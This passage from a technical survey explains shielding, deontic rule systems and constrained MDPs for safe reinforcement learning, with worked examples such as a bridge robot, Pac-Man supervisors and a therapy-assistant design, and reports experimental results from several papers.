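where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the usual way of solving this equation approaches the answer from below. A program that stops early therefore underestimates the risk, and their shield uses an upper bound instead.

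Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 when it backs up from cell 3. Then V is 1 on cells 4 and 5, 0.1 on cell 3, and 0 on cells 1 and 2. A simple shield calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and allows the action if the risk is at most some limit. With a limit of 0.2, this shield allows the step from cell 2 to cell 3, whose risk is 0.1.

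If parcels keep arriving on cell 3, the robot can fetch one, back up and return for the next. Each trip passes the test, but the chance of hitting the person rises to 19% after two trips, 27.1% after three and 65% after ten. Limiting the risk of each action therefore does not limit the risk of the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier probabilistic shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

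A shield with memory could solve this problem by allowing two trips and blocking the third, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

The proof uses a choice that depends on chance. In a version with the bridge robot, a fair coin sends the robot to a left or a right bridge, each with a person on it. The robot can wait, which is safe, or rush, which is certain to knock the person into the river. The rule limits the probability of harm to 0.5.

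| Policy | On the left bridge | On the right bridge | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rush | Wait | 0.5 |
| B | Wait | Rush | 0.5 |
| C | Rush | Rush | 1 |

Policies A and B obey the rule, so a maximally permissive shield must leave both unchanged. Policy C breaks the rule, so a safe shield must block rushing on at least one bridge. If it blocks rushing on the left, it also interferes with policy A, because a robot on the left bridge has behaved identically under A and C. If it blocks rushing on the right, it interferes with policy B for the same reason. No shield can therefore be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

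The difficulty is that a limit on probability, like a hyperproperty, concerns all possible runs, while the shield can observe only the current one. It has no record of what the robot would have done if the coin had landed the other way. When the limit is 0, the shield doesn't need that information, because rushing on either bridge breaks the rule.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

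Heck and colleagues propose shields that give up part of one guarantee. An *optimistic* shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation the current run did not reach. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken and intervenes only when the total exceeds the limit. This never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let unsafe ones through. On the left bridge, rushing adds a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, and the same calculation allows rushing on the right. The shield therefore leaves Policy C unchanged, even though that policy always causes harm.

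A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows a risky action only after the agent has acted safely enough to make up for that assumption. It keeps every policy within the limit, but here it blocks rushing on both bridges and so interferes with A and B.

A *saturated* shield keeps the safety guarantee but can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. One such shield allows rushing only on the left bridge, and another only on the right. Neither is mathematically better, but the designer's choice between them determines the people on which bridge bear the risk. A third saturated shield allows rushing on each bridge with a probability of up to 0.5. This shares the risk equally, as the lottery between identical applicants did.

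Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no direct algorithm for computing one. They build toward one step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program goes through a log of what the agent tried to do and allows each choice if even the most dangerous policy permitted by the enlarged shield would stay within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because allowing an early choice can leave too little room within the limit for a later, more useful one.

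The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until each run ends to add choices. If it added them during a run, it would allow rushing whether the coin sent the robot left or right. Each shield along the way would be safe, but the agent could still follow policy C.

### How much the shields allowed

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward, with a 20% limit on the probability of the bad outcome. The "local" shield compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available at that moment, so it has no guarantee for the whole run. The program built the "log-based" shield from a million of the agent's steps.

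| Task | Risk with no shield | Actions allowed, classical | Actions allowed, local | Risk, local | Actions allowed, log-based | Risk, log-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 47.9% | 90.8% | 9.7% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 74.3% | 20.0% |

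The classical shield reduced the risk to zero in all four tasks, but in the corridor it blocked 98% of the agent's actions. The local shield exceeded the limit in two tasks. In the large drone task, it allowed more actions than the log-based shield at a lower risk, but a designer could not have relied on this in advance. Pessimistic shields were about as restrictive as classical ones. An optimistic shield allowed 96.7% of actions in the large drone task, with a risk of 58.6%.

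The log-based shield also interfered with agents that didn't need it. A cautious agent in the small drone task had a risk of 1.4% without a shield, far below the 20% limit, yet the log-based shield blocked about 15% of its actions.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the shield's designer knows how likely the wheels are to slip. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead use samples to estimate a range for each such probability. Their shield keeps the risk within the limit even if every true probability is the worst value in its range. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence.

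If the robot backs up from cell 3 a hundred times without slipping, the 95% range for its slip probability still extends to 3.6%. The ranges must be even wider to cover every transition in the model at once.

One study compared robust shields with a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact. In tests that included the game Pac-Man, the shield based on exact frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when it had few or moderately many samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit. They earned less at first, but with more samples they approached the reward possible with a perfect model. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that the program couldn't construct a robust shield.

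Each evaluation used only 15 runs, which can expose a badly unsafe shield but can't confirm a very low rate of breaches. The evidence for such a low rate is the proof. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the researchers collected them in a simulator.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that their shield blocks every unsafe policy and allows every safe one. This is compatible with the theorem about the two bridges because their agent must declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk between possible next states. Under policy A, the robot would reserve all the permitted risk for the left bridge before the coin fell, and the shield would then block rushing on the right.

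### Shields in MiniGrid

Shields are rarely used in practical reinforcement learning, which Pranger and Könighofer attribute mainly to a lack of convenient tools. They built a Python library, TempestPy, that computes shields and connects them to standard training software. They also extended MiniGrid, a popular set of grid environments, with slippery tiles and moving opponents. Their version automatically generates the model needed to compute a shield.

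In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal past lava, on tiles where it slipped in a fixed direction with probability 0.1. The researchers trained some agents without a shield and others with shields that limited each action's risk to 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but they kept falling in throughout training, so average reward can look acceptable while the harm continues.

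In the other environment an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of capture. It guarded against the worst possible moves, although the opponent followed a fixed route. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent and their reward stayed low. The shield improved performance here because it handled the harder part of the task, which was avoiding the opponent.

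### What shielding costs

Shielding slows learning more when the quickest route is also the dangerous one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a 20×20 grid where the shortest way to the goal led past lava. The unshielded agent learned the direct route almost immediately. The shielded agent, which had to keep its risk of falling into the lava below 1%, took much longer to find a safe route but eventually earned nearly the full reward. In their other tasks, shielding slowed learning only slightly. The shielded agents also earned much more than agents trained by two methods that build the risk limit into the learning process.

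Some of the lost reward is due to the rule rather than the shield. In another of their tasks, an agent had to keep a video buffer from running empty but could use its fast download option in at most half the steps. The shielded agent sometimes ran out of data, but any agent that obeyed the rule would face the same trade-off. The shield's own drawback is that it interferes with safe policies. Heck and colleagues showed that this interference is unavoidable when a rule tolerates some risk and the shield has access only to the current run.

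Computation grows with the number of states, which grows quickly with the number of things the shield must track. A robot on a 20×20 grid has 400 possible positions. Adding one person gives 160,000 combinations, and adding a second gives 64 million. An automaton that remembers ten different situations multiplies the total by ten.

Designers reduce the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, each coin doubles the number of states because it may or may not still be there, but coins have no effect on safety. Even without the coins, the model that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in 2025 had more than 100,000 states for a 15×19 board with a single ghost. Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool works only for small state spaces because it lists every state separately. Using a finished shield takes much less computation than building one. The shields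 that Heck and colleagues built during runs could check at least 700 actions a second, compared with at least 2,200 for classical shields.

Writing the model may take the most work. Often someone must also write a function that translates camera images or other sensor data into the model's states. If that function puts the person on the wrong cell, the shield protects the wrong cell. Delayed data causes similar errors, since a pedestrian may have moved after the camera took the picture. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to delayed observations and tests shields in driving simulators.

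Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can tell which actions are unsafe in a situation without some knowledge of their consequences. A program can learn that knowledge instead of receiving it from a designer. *ProSh* (2025) does this with a *critic*, a network that learns to estimate the risk of each action. The shield's guarantee then depends on how accurately the critic has learned to estimate risk, and the theory mainly covers environments without chance events.

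A wrong model can also disable a classical shield. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, the shield allows every action. Suppose the bridge robot's model limits people to one cell per turn, and a child runs two. The shield would then let the robot step onto an occupied cell, unless the designer had added a rule to stop the robot whenever the model fails.

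## Writing moral rules that a shield can check

The shields described so far block actions that could cause an accident. A designer could use the same mechanism to block actions that are wrong but not dangerous, such as passing on a secret or breaking a promise. Rules against these actions are harder to write because most have exceptions and two rules can conflict.

*Deontic logic*, the branch of logic that deals with what agents ought to do, adds three operators to ordinary statements. O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that p is forbidden, and P(p) that p is permitted. Obligation is enough to define the other two:

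F(p) = O(¬p) and P(p) = ¬O(¬p).

Suppose a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, and the parent's child then has to go to hospital. Most people would say that the promise yields to the emergency. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use this case, known as Plato's dilemma, to show what goes wrong in the best-known deontic logic:

1. The parent has two obligations, O(dinner) and O(hospital).
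2. Going to the hospital means missing the dinner. In this logic, whatever an obligatory act entails is obligatory too, so O(¬dinner).
3. The logic also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so O(dinner) implies that O(¬dinner) is false.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the parent is obliged to do everything, including setting fire to the restaurant.

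The designer can keep the rules separate and rank them, which is shorter than writing every exception into a rule. A rule such as "keep promises unless your child needs to go to hospital" would also need exceptions for a neighbour's child, a stranger who collapses in the street, and so on.

### Ranking the rules

Drechsler and Plump's Formal Raising ranks rules by priority, and a program counts how many rules each available action would break at each priority level. It compares two actions at the highest level where their counts differ and prefers the one with the lower count. In the proposal's sample list, protecting life has priority 100 and keeping commitments has priority 30. Going to the promised dinner breaks the first rule and going to the hospital breaks the second, so the program chooses the hospital. It still records the promise as broken, which a written exception to the second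 rule would have hidden.

The designer can also mark a rule as *hard*. The program then rejects any action that breaks it, unless every available action breaks a hard rule.

Under this ranking, one breach at a higher level outweighs any number of breaches below it. An action that violates someone's autonomy (priority 70) ranks worse than one that involves a lie, a leaked secret and a broken promise. The size of a breach doesn't matter either, because each rule is either broken or kept. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a fixed order may be too rigid. Hatschka and colleagues allow weights within a level, so that three lesser duties with weight 1 can together balance a greater duty with weight 3. Someone then has to choose the weights as well as the order.

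### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE, a three-module design that places ranked rules around an existing AI agent.

The *moral module* stores rules that link facts to types of action, such as "if information is private, protect it". It finds the rules that apply to the situation, drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked rule, and passes on a list of permitted types of action. It works with types of action because moral rules concern things like protecting privacy, which many different sentences can do.

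The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, which might be a language model. It chooses the action of a permitted type that best serves its task.

The *guard* checks whether the chosen action fits. It blocks an action that doesn't, and can request another or suggest one. Jahn and colleagues note that in some applications the guard may be just a shield computed from moral rules. In others, the check may give only a probability that the action fits.

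A *moral advisor* outside the system, such as an overseer or a committee of experts, can object to an action, say what the agent should have done, and give the reason. The moral module turns the objection into a new rule.

Jahn and colleagues demonstrate GRACE on a hypothetical therapy assistant. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second rule takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so only the privacy rule applies. The assistant can't alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing, and the guard approves because this discloses no private information.

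The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy. The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The moral module has no ranking between reporting and the patient's wishes, so it permits both reporting and not intervening. The decision-making module chooses to make a call, which the guard would block if the number were not an emergency number.

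The example makes the reasoning easy to follow, and anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the rule responsible. But it is only worked out on paper, so it gives no evidence about how the design would perform with a real language model or real patients. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but they have yet to measure how reliably the full system follows its rules or how much it slows the agent down. In the example, the part of the system that has no moral rules of its own also makes the most serious choice, which is whether to call for help.

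### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran experiments using the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food in a maze where two ghosts wander. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts vulnerable for a while, and Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a vulnerable ghost. The researchers trained an agent to score highly and then added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

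Their *normative supervisor* works like a pre-shield: before each move, it limits the agent to actions that break no rule. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield in advance, but the supervisor runs a theorem prover at every step, so the designer can change the rules without recomputing a shield or retraining the agent.

The supervisor can't apply "do not eat ghosts" directly, because Pac-Man can only move in one of four directions or stop. The designers therefore added definitions. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost could reach the cell to the north.

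The table shows the results of 1,000 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | 0 |

The vegan rule hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The stricter rules prevented every violation but hurt Pac-Man's play. The last set of rules made winning impossible because it kept Pac-Man out of the areas around the power pellets, which contain food he needs to win. Pac-Man could still win when he had to avoid only the pellets, but the agent had trained without this rule and kept favouring moves that the supervisor blocked. Sometimes its next choice was to stop, and it stood still until a ghost caught it.

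Neufeld and colleagues compare these results with those of an earlier agent that learned to avoid ghosts through training. That agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, so the supervisor was no better at preventing violations. The supervisor's advantages are that people can read and change its rules and that it logs the circumstances of each violation.

The supervisor also checks only the next move, whereas a classical shield works backwards from bad outcomes. This matters for duties that require foresight, such as Hatschka and colleagues' example, "see to it that the child stays dry". An agent that never pours water on the child can still fail this duty by letting the child go out just before it rains.

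### The ethical governor

An older design, the *ethical governor*, applied the idea to armed drones. Its 2009 prototype sits between a drone's control program and the drone's weapons. It checks every proposed attack against a list of prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war, and a list of obligations from the mission's orders. The governor allows an attack only if some obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. It then looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and cancels the attack if the expected harm is too great relative to the target's military importance.

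The demonstration simulated missions in which the drone's control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor cancelled the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might have died.

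These two cases show that the program applies its rules as intended. They provide little evidence about real attacks, because the figures for weapon damage and acceptable harm were hypothetical, and the design assumes that the drone can reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

### When every action breaks a rule

If Pac-Man is in a corridor between two vulnerable ghosts, it might eat one whether it moves or stays still. A classical shield can't help here because it guarantees safety only from states where a safe action exists.

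The normative supervisor responds by choosing a lesser evil. It scores each action by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it breaks, and lets the agent choose among the highest-scoring actions. Neufeld and colleagues based this on a principle that an ancient Indian school of philosophy used to settle conflicts between commands in the Vedas, the Hindu scriptures. The score gives every rule the same weight, so a broken promise would count as much as a death unless the designer also ranked the rules.

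In Formal Raising, ranking the rules settles most conflicts. If two actions break equally many rules at every level, the program reports that the case is undecided. It also reports when every action breaks a hard rule. A person can then decide or add a rule. This is more transparent than choosing arbitrarily, but it helps little when the decision is urgent, because waiting for an answer may cause harm.

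The ethical governor avoids the problem by always allowing the drone to hold fire, so its prohibitions outrank its obligations in every case. This works only where doing nothing is acceptable. It was not acceptable for the therapy assistant, which left a patient in danger by doing nothing.

A ranking of duties determines what the system will do, but people can still disagree about whether the ranking is right. In the bridge example from Dargasz, the robot has a duty to rescue people from the river and a duty not to push anyone in. These duties conflict when someone is drowning and another person blocks the bridge. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue higher, and so pushes the second person off the bridge, is arguably justified. Many people would rank the duties the opposite way, and the mechanism would enforce their ranking just as reliably.

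### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties apply only because the agent has already broken another duty. For example, if the bridge robot knocks someone into the river, it ought to raise the alarm. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*.

Rules that say what to do once another rule has been broken are easy to confuse with exceptions. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a cottage that must not have a fence, but whose fence must be white if it has one. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule. Rewriting the rules as "no fence unless it is white" removes the contradiction but makes a white fence acceptable, when the owner should not have a fence at all. A rule that cottages by the sea may have fences is a real exception. Owners there break no rule by having a fence, and it can be any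 colour.

A classical shield can't guide an agent after a breach, because its calculation excludes every state in which the agent has broken the rule. Neufeld and colleagues also argue that temporal logic, the usual language for writing a shield's rules, is unsuited to duties that apply after a breach. It describes what happens over time and can't express that something ought to be true when it isn't.

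Their supervisor uses a deontic logic that can express this. To test it, they added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then reran the supervisor on a recorded position in which Pac-Man could not avoid breaking the vegan rule. This time it recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would have broken both rules.

The same need arises in offices. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi and Finin, 2026) proposes a rule checker for AI agents that can require follow-up actions, such as notifying the head of information security, and can waive a duty in specified circumstances. Like the supervisor, it runs outside the model, so the model's training doesn't affect the rules.

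Rules that take effect after a breach can also make the breach worthwhile. In another test, Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat ghosts freely once it had eaten one. Over 1,000 games, it broke the vegan rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain rule. They believe the extra points taught the agent to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. But the extra ghosts could come mostly from the new permission, and the difference between 55 breaches and 43 could be due to chance. Neufeld and colleagues propose withholding any reward that results from a breach.

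That remedy changes the agent's training, and later work goes further. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for breaking rules, including contrary-to-duty rules. Such an agent can plan ahead to avoid breaking rules, but its compliance depends on how well the training worked.

### Reasons missing from the list

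The therapy assistant ignored the danger to the patient because it had no rule about danger. Dargasz's robot likewise continues its delivery past a drowning person until it learns that drowning is a reason to help. Neither system would report a problem, because their existing rules give a clear answer. Formal Raising's warning about undecided cases has the same limitation, since it can show that two actions are tied but not that the program has left out a consideration that would have changed the result.

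Jahn and colleagues think no fixed list could cover everything that comes up in therapy, so they rely on the advisor to add reasons case by case. But the advisor can correct a mistake only after it happens, and only if the advisor notices it.

The resulting rules can also depend on which case came first. GRACE ranks a new rule above every rule that applied in the case the advisor criticised. In the demonstration, only the privacy rule applied, so the duty to report danger outranked only privacy. If the patient's first message had included the request not to intervene, the rule about wishes would also have applied, and GRACE would have responded to the same objection by ranking reporting above both. From then on, the assistant would have had to report the danger, whereas in the demonstration it may stay silent, even though the advisor's opinion is the same in both versions.

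Neufeld and colleagues found a missing rule by reading the supervisor's logs. They had relaxed the vegan rule so that it protected only the blue ghost, yet in a trial of 100 games Pac-Man ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost became vulnerable only after the supervisor had approved the move. They added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. In a longer test with a better-trained agent, the problem didn't occur even without the new rule, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the gap.

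### Who writes the rules

People have to write the rules, rank them, define which actions count as breaking them, and revise all of this after mistakes. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could draft formal rules from policy documents. Software would check the drafts for contradictions, and human experts would approve them.

A system built this way doesn't need learned values for whatever its rules cover. Nobody trained the Pac-Man agent to avoid eating ghosts, and its policy still favours eating them whenever the supervisor allows it. GRACE does learn from its advisor, but it stores each lesson as a written rule that people can read, dispute and delete, rather than as a change to a network's weights. The values come from the people who write and correct the rules. The structure can guarantee that the agent follows the current rules, as long as the system has recognised the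 situation correctly.

Learned behaviour is still needed where blocking actions isn't enough. In Dargasz's design, a shield stops the robot from pushing people into the river, but a trained network has to carry out the rescues. Drechsler and Plump also want to use the rules in training, by turning the program's verdicts into examples and feedback for the model. A model trained this way might propose fewer bad actions, but the guarantee would still come from checking each action against the rules.

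## Limits on expected harm in constrained decision problems

Classical shields allow no risk of a breach, which can leave an agent with almost no permitted actions. A designer can instead express harm as a number and limit how much the agent causes on average.

A *constrained MDP* is a Markov decision process in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 when a delivery robot knocks someone over and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the limit. The problem is to find the policy that

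maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to the average over all possible runs, so it is a hyperproperty.

### A price on harm

Suppose the robot has two routes. Route A crosses a busy market, earns 10 and has a 0.2 chance of knocking someone over. Route B goes round the market, earns 4 and harms nobody. The limit on expected harm is 0.05.

If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and its expected harm is 0.2p. The limit therefore allows p to be at most 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 5.5. The best policy is to choose at random, crossing the market a quarter of the time. A robot that couldn't randomize would have to take route B every time and earn 4.

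The usual way to solve such problems turns the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of harm and is never negative. Imagine an opponent who sets λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without end by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

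At a fixed price λ, route A scores 10 − 0.2λ and route B scores 4.

| Price of harm | Score of A | Score of B | Best policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | Always A | 0.2 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | 0 to 0.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | Always B | 0 |

No fixed penalty makes the right mixture the only best choice. If the penalty is below 30, the robot breaks the limit. If it is above 30, the robot earns 1.5 less reward than it could within the limit. At exactly 30, every mixture scores the same, including those that break the limit. The figure of 30 is also the extra reward the robot could earn per unit of extra harm allowed. For example, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let it take route A 30% of the time and earn 5.8, which is 0.3 more reward for 0.01 more harm.

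### Why training breaks the limit

A designer with a complete model of the environment can solve the problem before the robot moves. The unknowns are how many times, on average, the policy takes each action in each state. Expected total reward and expected total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so linear programming, a standard method, can maximise reward while keeping cost under the limit. The guarantee that expected cost stays under the limit depends on the model being accurate.

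Without a model, the agent has to learn by trial and error. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. A common rule for the price is

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is the average cost in recent runs and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls, though never below 0, while it is under.

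Suppose η is 10, the price starts at 0, and the robot always takes the higher-scoring route, or route A if they tie. On route A, the price rises by 10 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 1.5 each round, so the robot causes four times the permitted harm for 20 rounds before the price reaches 30. One more round on route A raises the price to 31.5. The robot then switches to route B, and the price falls by 0.5 each round, returning to 30 after three rounds. From then on, the robot repeats one round of A and three of B.

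The robot's average behavior over the cycle matches the best policy. But the robot never follows that policy in any round, and if training stops, it will either always cross the market or never cross it. Real training programs change the policy gradually, which makes the swings between these extremes smaller.

They also have to estimate the harm from a limited number of runs. In ten runs on route A, there is an 11% chance that nobody gets hurt, in which case the penalty on harm falls when it should rise.

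*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the best policy only in the limit of infinite data, so this is a guarantee at the optimum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may exceed the limit on harm while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards as well. One variant adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, but according to *CSPO* (2026), this can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate when the policy is a deep network.

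### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep every update within the limit. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the program estimates how a small change in the network's weights would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those whose predicted cost stays under the limit, and checks the result before accepting it. These predictions are reliable only for small changes, so CPO also keeps each new policy close to the old one. Because the predictions are still estimates, an update that passes the check can break the limit.

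Two years later Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In their tests, CPO usually failed to stay within the limits. Simpler Lagrangian methods mostly succeeded, but got less reward than agents without a limit. Researchers now use a successor called Safety Gymnasium.

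### ProSh and its risk budget

*ProSh* adds a shield to a constrained MDP. The agent starts each run with a risk budget equal to the limit, and at each step the program does the following:

1. The policy proposes a probability for each action, together with an allowance for the harm that may follow it.
2. The critic, the network that has learned to predict harm, estimates the least harm that can follow each action. The shield raises any allowance that is lower than this estimate.
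3. If the average allowance fits the remaining budget, the shield leaves the proposal alone. Otherwise it mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, just often enough to make the average fit.
4. The agent draws an action at random from the result. Its allowance, adjusted for the state the agent reaches, becomes the new budget.

Suppose the delivery robot proposes to take route A every time. The critic estimates harm of 0.2 for route A and 0 for route B, and the budget is 0.05. The shield makes the robot take route B 75% of the time, which is exactly the best policy. A shield with zero tolerance would block route A altogether.

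If the critic wrongly put the harm on route A at 0.1, the shield would allow that route half the time, and the expected harm would be twice the limit. *ProSh* proves a bound on the damage from such errors. As long as the starting budget covers the least harm the critic considers possible, the expected total cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. The bound holds throughout training and in environments with chance events, which the proof that the shield preserves the best policy doesn't cover.

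The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and the critic's error never exceeds 0.01, the bound still allows a cost of 2 above the budget, which is 40 times the delivery robot's limit. The bound is a guarantee given a model, and the model is a network that is still learning. Early in training, Δ may be large, and nobody knows its size.

In tests on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per method, ProSh never exceeded the limit in the two tasks that required a robot to run fast without speeding. In two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it kept to the limit after a few steps. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal past hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between training runs extended above it.

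CPO and a basic Lagrangian method broke the limit in all six tasks. Lagrangian methods had done better in the original Safety Gym tests, which paired them with other learning algorithms. A stricter method, PPO-Saute, was consistently safe but earned hardly any reward in the two goal tasks. In those two tasks, ProSh earned more than PPO-Saute and somewhat less than CPO.

### Good averages and bad runs

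Suppose one robot knocks over one person in each of 5 runs out of 100, and another knocks over five people in a single run and nobody in the other 99. Both have an expected harm of 0.05 people knocked over per run, so a constrained MDP that limits only expected harm treats them alike.

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) studied this difference in Craftax, a survival game. An agent trained only for score killed a harmless creature in 95% of games and averaged 37.1 points. Reducing the killings to almost none lowered the score by about 16%, whichever method the researchers used.

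They then compared agents with similar scores that still killed occasionally. One agent received a fixed penalty for each killing. A second used a Lagrangian with a limit of, on average, 0.5 killings per game. The third had an objective that applied to each game separately. It subtracted one point per killing and, after the second killing, also cancelled nearly all of that game's score.

| Method | Average score | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
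|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Objective for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The Lagrangian agent's limit applied only to the average across games, so its few bad games did not break it. The gap was wider in a second test, where each unit of wood cut beyond a quota of eight counted as a violation. The Lagrangian agent committed more than one violation in 55% of games, compared with 10% for the agent with the per-game objective. Each method had only three training runs, and one run in the wood-cutting test collapsed.

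Singh and colleagues recommend a limit on the average where only the long-run total matters, as with power consumption. They reject it for harms that good conduct in another run can't offset. Their own method makes such harms rare but doesn't eliminate them, since the agent still exceeded its quota in 0.4% of games.

### Moral principles as constraints

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate a system's task from its morality. The reward describes the task, and a moral principle divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A program then finds the acceptable policy with the highest reward. They wrote simplified versions of three ethical theories in this form:

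- For divine command theory, the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering any of them.
- For prima facie duties, which can conflict, neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. This makes the problem a constrained MDP.
- For virtue ethics, the policy may take an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state.

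The tests used a simulated car crossing a city. The *price of morality* is defined as the most value the car loses, from any starting point, by following a moral principle. Reward depended on travel time, so the price roughly measures delay.

| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Also slow down among many pedestrians | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
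| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Copy drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

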